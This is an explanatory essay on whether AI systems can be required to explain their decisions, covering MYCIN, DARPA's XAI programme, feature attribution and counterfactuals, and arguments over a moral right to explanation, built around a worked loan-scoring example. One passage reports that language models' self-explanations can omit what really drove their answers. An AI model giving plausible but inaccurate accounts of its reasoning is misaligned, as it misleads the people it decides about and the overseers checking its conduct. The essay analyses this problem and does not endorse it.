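# Can advanced AI be required to explain itself to everyone?

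## What is being asked, and of which systems

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced its output. Engineers have wanted it since the 1970s, largely to fix their own programs and to win over the professionals who were supposed to use them. There is now also a broader demand that an advanced AI should be able to explain how it works to anyone who uses it or is affected by it, not only to its developers.

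In February 2020 Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry joined the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute, in signing a version of this demand, the academy's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020). The signatories thought it essential to consider a "duty of explanation", and wanted AI devices to give individuals information about the logic behind algorithmic decisions. Their list of principles states more briefly that "in principle, AI systems must be explainable". On the declaration's website, in Rome Call for AI Ethics' *The call*, that principle has become "AI systems must be understandable to all".

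Being explainable, being understandable, and providing information about the logic behind an algorithm are three different demands. A credit-scoring program might be explainable, in that a statistician with the files and a week to study them could work out why it turned someone down, and still be understandable to almost nobody. Information about the algorithm's logic could be provided in a leaflet that is identical for every applicant.

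The worry behind such statements is more about power than engineering. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (May 2026), Pope Leo XIV warns that when algorithms decide who gets opportunities or resources, no human is accountable, and a "veneer of neutrality" makes injustice hard to challenge, according to Deseret News (2026). That is a good reason to want someone to answer for the decision, but it leaves open whether that has to be the machine.

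### The questions inside the demand

When a bank refuses a woman a loan on the advice of a computer model and she asks why, it could give her two kinds of explanation. It could describe how the model works in general, by weighing income, debts and payment history in a way it learned from past loans. Or it could tell her that she was refused because she missed two payments last spring. *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, a 2017 report by Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues from law, computer science and cognitive science, makes the same distinction. It notes that a person can explain gravity without mentioning a particular falling object, or how to bake a cake without having a particular cake in mind, but it uses "explanation of a decision" to mean an account of one particular outcome. Such an account helps the woman, while a general one may be true and complete and still not help her. But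 an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats whole groups of applicants fairly would learn very little from the explanation of her case.

An explanation could come from three sources. The company that built the model knows what data went into it and how it performed in tests. The bank knows how it used the model's score, where it set the cut-off, and whether a member of staff looked at the file. The model itself may be able to give an account, if it is the kind of system that produces words. People who ask that AI "explain itself" have picked the third source, often without arguing for it, though the company and the bank could in principle put right much of what worries the pope.

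The audience matters as much. Developers want to fix faults. Auditors, outsiders who inspect a system on behalf of a regulator or the public, want to check it against a standard. Users want to know when to rely on it. Decision-subjects, the people a decision is about, want to know what happened to them and whether they can contest it. They may never use the system themselves. At the bank, the loan officer is the user and the applicant is the decision-subject. The public may want to know whether anyone should be using the system at all. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, calls explainability a contradictory notion because it is unclear whether the aim is to explain models to their developers or their users, and whether it is to improve the model or to account for its decisions. "Contradictory" seems too strong, because different explanations can serve different audiences,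 as a car's workshop manual and dashboard do. But a company that promises "explainability" without saying for whom can keep its promise with whichever explanation is cheapest to produce.

Finally, a requirement to explain can come from morality, law or design. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe circumstances that create a moral requirement, in which society holds a decision-maker obligated to explain whether or not a statute does. The much-debated right to explanation in European data protection law is an example of a legal requirement. A design requirement arises when a buyer or an engineer writes explanation into the specification because people will not or should not use the product without it. The source matters because the consequences of failure differ. An engineer who cannot meet a design requirement can drop it or build something else. But if no system of a certain kind can meet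 a moral or legal requirement, the requirement amounts to a ban on using that kind of system for the decisions in question.

### From printed rules to learned weights

The conclusions of the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were fairly easy to explain. Engineers built these programs by writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. The best documented is MYCIN, a research system built at Stanford to advise physicians on bacterial infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one of MYCIN's rules in full. If an organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard dye test) and round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. MYCIN reached its advice by chaining such rules together, and it kept a record of every goal it pursued and every rule it tried. It could therefore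 explain a conclusion by printing the relevant rules in English.

In one recorded consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on: the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, it probably belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brings up the next goal in the chain, identifying the organism. The physician can also go down the chain by typing HOW to see how the program established a fact. For the point about oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule. For the result of the dye test, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question where the physician entered it.

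This facility began as a debugging aid. According to the MYCIN team's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code. At the weekly meetings, the group realised that translating the rule into English would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor. Almost ten years later, the team surveyed 200 physicians, who ranked good explanations first among the requirements for a computer consultant they could accept.

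Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, describes expert systems as "naturally understandable by both developers and end-users". MYCIN's developers were less satisfied with their expert system. It could print a rule but contained no information about why the rule was true, which was a serious gap when the reader was a student. It treated each question separately from the rest of the conversation. It also misinterpreted questions, since some simple ones could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. And it could print only knowledge that was written as rules. The part of the program that chose drugs was ordinary code at first, and William Clancey had to look for a way to turn it into rules before the explanation routines could use it. So even in the most favorable case, a true record of the program's steps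 did not automatically give the reader an explanation.

What MYCIN did have was a guarantee about where its explanations came from. The rule on the screen was the rule that had run.

Rules had a different weakness: exceptions multiplied faster than engineers could write them down. *Erklärbare KI* (Wenke, 2026), an interview with the Bremen computer scientist Rolf Drechsler, gives the example of a chair, defined as a thing with four legs, a seat and a back. Anyone can follow that definition, but it leaves out office chairs, which don't have four legs.

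Neural networks avoid this by learning from examples. A network is a long calculation in which the input, turned into numbers, passes through many layers of multiplication and addition, with simple cut-offs in between. The multipliers are called weights. To train a network to judge loan applications, engineers start with random weights, feed in past applications whose outcome they know, measure how far the network's output is from the right one, and have a computer adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this many times. The engineers choose the data and the procedure, but nobody chooses the value of any particular weight, and large networks have billions of them.

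Such a network is a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other, even though its engineers can read every weight. Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a lender's network that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. If the lender prints all the facts and weights, the explanation is exact but useless. If it names only the one or two most important facts, the applicant can understand the explanation, but it omits the other facts that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues are less concerned, because the law usually requires human decision-makers to explain only whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. They judge that AI systems can generally provide this too, though sometimes with considerable effort.

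### DARPA and the field of explainable AI

The research field that grew up around this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI. Its largest early push came from DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency, which ran a programme from May 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha define explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Only the first of these abilities concerns the reasons for a particular output.

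Like MYCIN's builders before it, DARPA wanted explanations to reach the people who would use a system as well as the engineers who made it. At a meeting for would-be contractors, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described the intended user as someone who depends on the system's decisions, recommendations or actions. That user should be able to find out why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct it. A year later Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, used a picture of a cat to illustrate the change DARPA hoped for. Networks at the time would output "This is a cat", with a probability of 0.93, while future networks would also list the animal's fur, whiskers and claws and show the part of the image that mattered.

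Eleven teams tried to build such systems, using three broad strategies. Some altered neural networks so that they learned features a person could recognise. Others used kinds of model with a more readable structure from the start. The third strategy was to leave the network unchanged, experiment on it from outside, and fit a simpler model to its behaviour. Gunning told AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, that one could train a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no tests) alongside a complex system and use the tree to explain it. He granted that the tree might not match what happens inside the system, whereas MYCIN's explanations were guaranteed to match its reasoning.

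According to William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, a twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation, and its members included Clancey himself, who had worked on MYCIN. DARPA held that nobody could score an explanation without trying it on people. It therefore planned to have users perform tasks with full explanations, partial ones or none, and to measure their satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance and whether they trusted the system to the right degree.

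DARPA's intended end user was someone using the system for work. The programme's two recurring examples are an intelligence analyst reviewing video and an operator sending out autonomous vehicles. In one illustration, the system flags a clip for the analyst as "Two trucks performing a loading activity" and explains why. That classification also matters a great deal to the trucks' drivers, but nothing in the programme's design provides them with an explanation.

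### When the system can answer in prose

A loan-scoring network outputs a number, so it cannot literally explain itself. Any explanation the applicant gets has to come from a person or a second piece of software. Language models can produce explanations themselves because they output words.

A language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a neural network trained to predict and produce text. Given "The capital of France is", it computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and "Paris" gets by far the highest. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Further training steers the model towards replies that people find useful, but it still produces them one fragment at a time.

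Activations are the lists of numbers that the network computes internally between input and output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations are computed anew for every text. For example, the word "bank" starts out as the same list of numbers in "she rowed to the bank" and "she borrowed from the bank". As the layers mix in information from the neighbouring words, the two lists become different. The model then predicts "mud" in the first case and "interest" in the second, but none of the numbers is labelled with what it represents.

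Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Suppose someone asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 2:40 and takes 95 minutes. The model may first write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, and that 2:40 plus 1:35 makes 4:15, and then answer 4:15. Because the model takes its own earlier text as input, these steps can help produce the answer. But they may leave out other things that contributed to it, since each word is computed from a great many activations that do not appear in the text.

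With such a model, anyone can type DARPA's first question, get a reply within seconds in plain language and at whatever level they ask for, and then ask follow-up questions. This seems to be what the Rome Call's signatories wanted. It also fixes two faults that bothered MYCIN's builders, the lack of background knowledge and of any sense of dialogue.

But the reply, which researchers call a self-explanation, is more output from the same process of prediction. Gunning and Aha had already described how engineers could train a second network, of the kind that writes captions for pictures, to generate explanations without identifying the features that the first network had used, so the explanations could be wrong. A language model does both jobs in one network, and it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing what a good reason sounds like. If a bank used one to screen applications,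 and an applicant asked why it had turned her down, it might cite her short time in her current job. That might be true, but the explanation would read just as well if the real reason were her postcode. Experimenters have found models leaving out what drove their answers. A physician who typed WHY to MYCIN could be sure of seeing the rule that the program was using, but the applicant cannot tell from the wording of an explanation whether it is true.

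## What counts as an explanation

Nobody can check an explanation without knowing what kind of explanation it is. The kinds are easiest to tell apart in a case where nothing is secret. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the following formula and lends to anyone who reaches 60:

score = 40 + 0.5 × income (in thousands of pounds) − 12 × missed payments + 2 × years at current address

One applicant earns £36,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 40 + 18 − 12 + 6 = 52, so the bank refuses her. Real lenders' models are more complicated, but this one is simple enough for anybody to check an explanation against it.

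### Causes, purposes and justifications

A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her could be asking for any of three kinds of explanation. A causal explanation cites what produced the outcome. For example, a missed payment cost her 12 points, and she was only 8 short of the pass mark. An intentional explanation cites somebody's purpose. The bank's managers, for example, set the pass mark at 60 because they wanted few borrowers to default. A normative explanation, or justification, gives reasons in favour of the decision, for instance that people who have missed one payment are more likely to miss others, and that a lender may fairly take this into account.

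People use "why" to ask for different kinds of explanation and rely on context to tell them apart. The philosopher Elanor Taylor points out in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) that an engineer who asks about the theft of a car wants to hear about forces and broken glass, while a friend of the thief wants to know the motives. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to be.

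Both questions have answers for the bank's 12-point penalty, because a person chose the number for a reason. If the bank used a neural network instead, it would have a purpose in using it, but there may be no purpose behind the individual weights. Saying "the system wanted to avoid risky borrowers" can therefore suggest an intention where there was only a training procedure. People will probably infer an intention anyway. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle, who argue that people give artificial agents human-like traits and therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour.

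Which of these the bank owes her is a moral question. One philosopher, Kate Vredenburgh, argues for causal and normative explanations stated as rules.

### Why this and not that

Miller's paper draws on more than 250 publications about how people explain things to each other. Its main finding is that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they usually want to know why something happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil." People often leave the foil unsaid, although the right answer depends on it.

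Suppose that last year, after two years at her address and with no missed payments, the applicant scored 62 and got a loan. If she asks why she was refused now but accepted last year, the answer is the missed payment. Suppose also that her neighbour, who has the same income and has also missed one payment, has lived next door for eight years and scores 62. If she asks why she was refused and he wasn't, the answer is her time at the address. The missed payment doesn't explain the difference between them, because they both have one. Both answers are true explanations of the same score of 52.

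People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes of the refusal, not its full causal history. Speakers are good at picking these causes, though with biases. Listeners find statistics less satisfying than causes. If the bank tells the applicant that most people with scores in the low fifties don't get loans, she will want to know why her score is that low. Finally, explaining is a social act, in which the speaker adjusts the account to what the listener seems to know already. Miller concludes that a system that extracts and displays a chain of causes has not yet explained anything to a layperson. MYCIN's printed rules had much the same shortcoming.

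This is good evidence about what people ask for and accept, but it doesn't show that short, well-chosen answers are accurate. Miller notes that an answer can satisfy people without being accurate. A speaker who wants to win trust may care more about persuading the listener than about giving the true cause. A bank that wanted to end the conversation could follow all of Miller's findings and still mislead her.

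### Three explanations of one score

Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose that an explanation of a decision should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The bank could try to answer them by describing the mechanism, dividing up the responsibility, or describing a change that would have led to approval.

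An account of the mechanism describes how the system gets from inputs to output. Here it is the formula, and anyone who has it can work out every possible applicant's score. For a neural network the equivalent is the list of weights. In *Six kinds of explanation for AI (one is useless)*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson calls explanations at this level "useless". She argues that an auditor asks a bank for its accounts, not for a map of its employees' synapses. That is a fair objection to printing weights, but a mechanism can also be described in less detail, and some researchers now try to translate a network's activations into words.

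A feature attribution divides responsibility for the output among the inputs. It needs a baseline to compare the applicant with. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, has missed 0.5 payments and has spent five years at the same address, which gives a score of 64. Our applicant scores 12 points lower. Her income accounts for −2 points, because she earns £4,000 less and each £1,000 is worth half a point. Her missed payment accounts for −6 and her shorter time at her address for −4.

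The shares depend on the baseline as well as on her. Another possible baseline is someone who earns £30,000, has missed no payments, has also spent three years at one address and scores 61. Against this baseline, her shares are +3 for income, −12 for the missed payment and 0 for the address. Her income now counts in her favour, though it counted against her under the previous baseline. Both results are correct because each baseline is a different foil, so readers can't interpret an attribution without knowing its baseline.

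A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to be different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving one with every automated decision. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. Our applicant could receive two such explanations. She would have scored 64 with no missed payment, and exactly 60 with an income of £52,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and they argued that none of this requires explaining the system's internal logic.

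To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for an altered applicant x′ who gets the desired score y′ while differing as little as possible from the real applicant x. It minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where f is the model, d measures the distance between the two applicants, and λ is a weight that the program raises until the score is close enough. Income and missed payments are in different units, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person. If incomes typically vary by 10 and missed payments by 1, a change of 16 in income has a distance of 1.6, and a change of 1 in missed payments has a distance of 1. Erasing the missed payment is therefore the "closest" change, even though the applicant cannot do it. Partly for this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

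They also tested the method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For three white students, the counterfactual that would give them an average predicted grade changed only the exam score. For two black students, it changed the exam score and also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race alone does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different output.

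### What the short explanations leave out

The short explanations so far have been fairly safe because the formula only adds things up. Now suppose the bank also ignores missed payments once an applicant has spent five years at the same address. Our applicant still scores 52 today. But if she waits two years, with the same income and no new missed payments, she scores 40 + 18 + 10 = 68 and gets the loan. Without the new rule, she would score 56.

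Both counterfactuals are still true. She would score 64 with no missed payment, and 60 if she earned £52,000. But neither includes the option of waiting. They could even do harm, because a counterfactual holds everything else constant, and in practice other things often change too. If she takes a £52,000 job in another town, her years at the address go back to zero, she scores 54, and the bank refuses her again.

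The attribution changes, although her score does not. The average applicant has spent five years at one address, so the new rule raises that applicant's score to 70. There are now 18 points to divide, and no obvious way to divide them, because the effect of a missed payment depends on the years at the address. SHAP, the most widely used attribution tool, uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with the average applicant, switches in the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. If the missed payment goes in first, it has no effect, and the address then lowers the score by 16. If the address goes in first, it lowers the score by 10, and the missed payment then lowers it by 6. SHAP averages each value's effect over all possible orders.

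| | Original formula | With the five-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant's score | 64 | 70 |
| Share of income | −2 | −2 |
| Share of missed payment | −6 | −3 |
| Share of years at address | −4 | −13 |
| Her score | 52 | 52 |

The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant would have trouble using it. A share of −3 makes the missed payment look minor, but without it she would score 12 points higher and get the loan. A share of −13 for being two years short of the average suggests 6.5 points a year, but the next year will add 2 points and the year after that 14. Even the formula as first printed is now misleading, because it omits the rule, and only the two together give the right answer for every applicant.

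### When attributions fail to predict a model's behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this kind of trouble is general among attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output on the baseline, as −2, −6 and −4 add up to 52 − 64. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

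Two models can behave differently near a particular case even though the attribution gives income exactly the same share in both. For example, more income might raise the score in one model and lower it in the other. Such a pair exists for any two ways of behaving near the case, as long as the models under consideration are moderately flexible, as neural networks are. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore cannot tell which way the model behaves. Whatever test she applies to the shares, its guaranteed rate of correct detections is no higher than its worst rate of false alarms, so she could do as well by tossing a coin.

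The proof relies on the baseline. The shares must add up to the difference between this case's score and the scores of other cases, which may be very unlike it, so changing how the model treats those cases changes the shares for this one. The five-year rule changed our applicant's shares even though it did not change the score of anyone with less than five years at an address.

A worst-case theorem shows that attributions can mislead, not that they usually do. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the standard methods exactly recover the behaviour of a model that only adds up its inputs, like the original formula. So they also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated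 Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. When both inputs are 1, only the first matters, since fixing it settles the result. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Fixing the first input at 1 moves the average to 1, and fixing only the second at 1 moves it to 1.25. The first input's contribution is therefore +0.25 if it is fixed first and −0.25 if it is fixed second, which averages to zero. The second input gets 0.25,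 even though changing it could not have changed the output while the first was 1.

SHAP correctly measures how each value shifts the expected output here, but few applicants would read a score of zero that way. Létoffé and colleagues propose corrected scores that credit an input only for helping to guarantee the output. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two tools' rankings, though their own figures are more mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a well-known set of flower measurements.

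Inputs that rise and fall together cause another difficulty. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such inputs can reflect the model, survive retraining and put every input in order all at once. Income and the ratio of debt to income, for example, carry much of the same information. If a bank trains its model twice, changing only the random starting point, it can get two equally good models, one relying mainly on income and the other on the ratio. The bank then has to change the ranking between models, give a wrong ranking for one of them, or declare a tie. Caraker and colleagues found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging over at least 25 trained models and accepting the ties.

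*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports a related result. Models of different types, such as decision trees and linear formulas, made equivalent predictions, but their explanations credited different inputs. The paper attributes this to the type of model rather than to chance in training, which does not fit easily with Caraker and colleagues' findings. Whichever the cause, the explanation can still be true of the model that refused the applicant, but she doesn't learn that the bank could have picked an equally accurate model and given her different reasons.

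Using several methods does not solve the problem, because they often disagree and can be wrong even when they agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between their explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes a test on features inside a language model. SHAP and two other methods broadly agreed about which features mattered, but their results matched poorly with what happened when the experimenters intervened on those features. The test covered one model and one task, so it is a reason for caution more than a general result.

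Counterfactuals have similar limits. According to *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), the recipient cannot reliably infer from them how a model treats similar cases unless something restricts how abruptly the output can change. For example, approval at £52,000 does not by itself imply approval at £53,000. The paper conjectures that short explanations of individual cases can be useful everywhere only if the model is already simple.

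As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. This can take many runs. In their example, checking whether a model reacts to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000, even when there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. But an applicant usually has a much narrower question. If the bank let her type in "five years at this address", she would see 68 at once, and she could choose the foil herself. Bryson thinks that probably every AI system that deals with people who didn't build it should allow this sort of probing.

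### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Even with a complete and accurate explanation, including the formula, the five-year rule and a way to try out changes, the applicant may think the refusal was wrong. Under the definition Miller adopts, a justification explains why a decision is good but does not necessarily describe how it was made.

Explanation and justification can each exist without the other. The black law students' counterfactuals correctly identified something the network's output depended on, but they support a complaint about that output rather than a defence of it. A loan officer might tell our applicant that the bank has to be careful with people who have just changed jobs. That may be a sensible policy, but the formula has no entry for employment, so the policy cannot be why the bank refused her.

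One reader of Bryson's post suggested asking the operators of AI systems for justifications instead of explanations. The reader argued that people often don't know the true reasons for their own decisions, and that a justification at least gives others something to challenge. This is partly right, since a loan applicant can dispute whether missed payments really predict default. But a bank can give a respectable reason for almost any refusal, including one that depended on race. A justification is a check on the bank only if the reason it gives actually led to the refusal, and finding that out takes a causal explanation.

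The model can seldom supply the rest. Taylor argues that people often want explanations to judge whether a decision was fair, which may require reasons that are difficult or impossible to extract from an automated system. She would rather evaluate such systems by their outcomes. Wachter and colleagues likewise expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. To justify its penalty, our bank would need records of how often people with one missed payment went on to repay, and a view about what it may fairly hold against them. If it had set the penalty at 3 points instead of 12, the applicant would have scored 61 and got the loan. The formula doesn't show that 12 is the better number, so the bank's staff would have to justify it themselves.

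## Whether people are owed an explanation

The bank's staff could tell the refused applicant how she scored 52 and why they take off 12 points for a missed payment. Whether they have to is a moral question. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) argues that they do, and several of the critics are responding to it.

Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what people and institutions may do at their own discretion. Because such limits are a burden, a right must protect an interest that is weighty, widespread and under threat, and it must do so better than the alternatives would. The burden must also be tolerable, which for her means that nobody could reasonably reject it. This differs from adding up benefits and burdens across everyone. A small saving for each of a million customers could outweigh the ruin of one in total, but that one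 customer could reasonably reject the arrangement.

Her argument then runs as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy" within hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque decision-making threatens that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide suitable explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. People therefore have a right to explanation against such institutions.

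### Putting one's own case

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to have a say in the rules, arrange one's conduct to meet them, and contest a mistaken or unfair decision. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of these. Police arrest him and cannot tell him the charge. He spends a year in a legal process whose rules he never learns, and then the authorities execute him. Because he doesn't know what the offence was, he couldn't have avoided it and can't show that he is innocent.

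The interest matters most in hierarchies, where the people at the top make rules for those below and often know little about how the rules affect them. This may be tolerable if people can easily leave. Vredenburgh therefore limits her argument to institutions that use coercive power, such as courts, and those that distribute goods people can hardly do without. A lender can belong to the second group even though nobody forces the applicant to borrow.

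Her main real-world example comes from Washington, DC, where in 2009 only 8% of eighth-graders were doing maths at the level expected for their grade. The city introduced a system called IMPACT to identify weak teachers, using a complex model owned by a private research company, and fired teachers partly because of the results. The teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues were among those fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain. A teacher in that position can't tell whether her score contains a mistake or what to do differently next year.

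Few critics deny that this is a bad position to be in. But Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar ones elsewhere in social and scientific policy. For example, if a health authority uses statistics to offer a screening test from the age of 50, nobody expects it to explain its reasons to every 49-year-old. This objection works against anyone who wants a right against machines only, but not against Vredenburgh, whose argument covers any opaque institution, including those without computers, such as Kafka's court.

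That reply leaves Vredenburgh defending a much larger right. Taylor points out that taking the case seriously would expose banks, hospitals, employers and police forces to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. She doesn't think this refutes the case, since justice sometimes requires an upheaval, but it means that the argument for the right has to be very strong. Vredenburgh thinks the upheaval would be smaller than it sounds. Under British guidance on workplace discipline, for instance, employers should already have clear rules and record their reasons for acting on them.

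### Evidence, audits and tests instead

Most critics attack the third premise, because there are other ways to catch bad decisions. Vredenburgh raises a difficult case against her own argument. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. All the applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US agency that handles job discrimination. The leaked score was enough evidence for the complaint, even though nobody had given Behm an explanation.

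She answers that most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Suppose an applicant learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She probably doesn't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign, so she doesn't know that she has anything to contest. She needs to know why the employer used the score, as well as that it did. People also need explanations to have a say in the rules. In 2017 the US communications regulator invited the public to comment on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all data equally. If it had only asked whether providers should treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question or known what to consider.

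This is a good argument for giving people reasons, but it's less clear that the reasons have to come from inside the model. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that people usually want to understand an algorithm in order to do something else, such as justify its decisions or prevent discrimination, and then mistake one possible means for the goal. A bank can check whether its model discriminates by feeding it pairs of applications that differ only in race and comparing the answers. Like Bryson, Krishnan doubts that a description of a network's inner workings would give anyone a reason. But as Pedeferri (2021) points out in a summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, she doesn't say that interpretability should be given up.

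The ethicist Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that regulators should approve an AI system for the particular tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, whether or not anybody can explain it. He argues that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths.

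For diagnosis this seems largely right. But the test has to measure the right thing, as one of London's own examples shows. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than average. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment kept more of them alive, so the prediction was correct for patients treated in the usual way. If a hospital had used it to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have died. London proposes testing a system on the exact decision it will be used for, and that would work here. But choosing the right test is much easier once a developer or an auditor has noticed what the model learned, so the example supports explanations for experts more than for patients.

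Credit also differs from medicine in that a patient and her doctor both want the correct diagnosis, while a borrower and a bank have partly opposed interests. The bank is also judging the borrower's conduct, which she may be able to change or defend. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (2020) argues that a reliable method can make a belief reasonable without supplying the moral justification that some high-stakes uses require. The bank may reasonably believe that people like our applicant default more often, but better accuracy figures won't settle whether refusing her for that reason is morally justified.

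Taylor would extend the focus on results to automated decisions generally. She argues that a system that consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility is objectionable, whatever produced the pattern. She compares this with the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which is based on what women face rather than what misogynists think. Britain's 2020 exam results fit her approach. A formula that replaced cancelled exams gave lower grades to pupils from schools with weak records, and people could see the injustice in the results.

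Outcomes are good evidence about groups but much less useful to an individual. Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well they can serve each of the purposes people want explanations for. Our applicant couldn't use a table of approval rates by postcode to find out what she could do to get a loan, or to discover that the missed payment on her file was somebody else's.

Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 100 of them because of a wrong entry in their file. An auditor who checked 500 refusals at random would find about five of the errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate roughly, but about 95 people would still be wrongly refused. Most of them would spot the error if the lender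 told them which entry had counted against them, because they know their own payment history and the auditor doesn't. These cases are rare, but nobody can pick them out in advance, which is a reason to explain every refusal.

Helping a few people is a good reason to give everyone an explanation only if explanations take fairly little work to produce. Printing one line of a file 10,000 times to help 100 people is obviously worthwhile, but commissioning 10,000 studies of a neural network to help them would not be. The third premise therefore depends on the fourth.

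### What the bank would have to provide

Vredenburgh sees a dilemma, because a short explanation may omit what matters, while a full one may be useless to anyone who can't afford an expert. Tailoring each explanation to the person could solve this, but the institution would have to collect a great deal of information about everybody. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan's *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds a moral difficulty. A lender that chooses which factors to mention has to decide what is best for the borrower, and to choose well it must pry further into her life. The paper calls this "paternalism in the name of autonomy".

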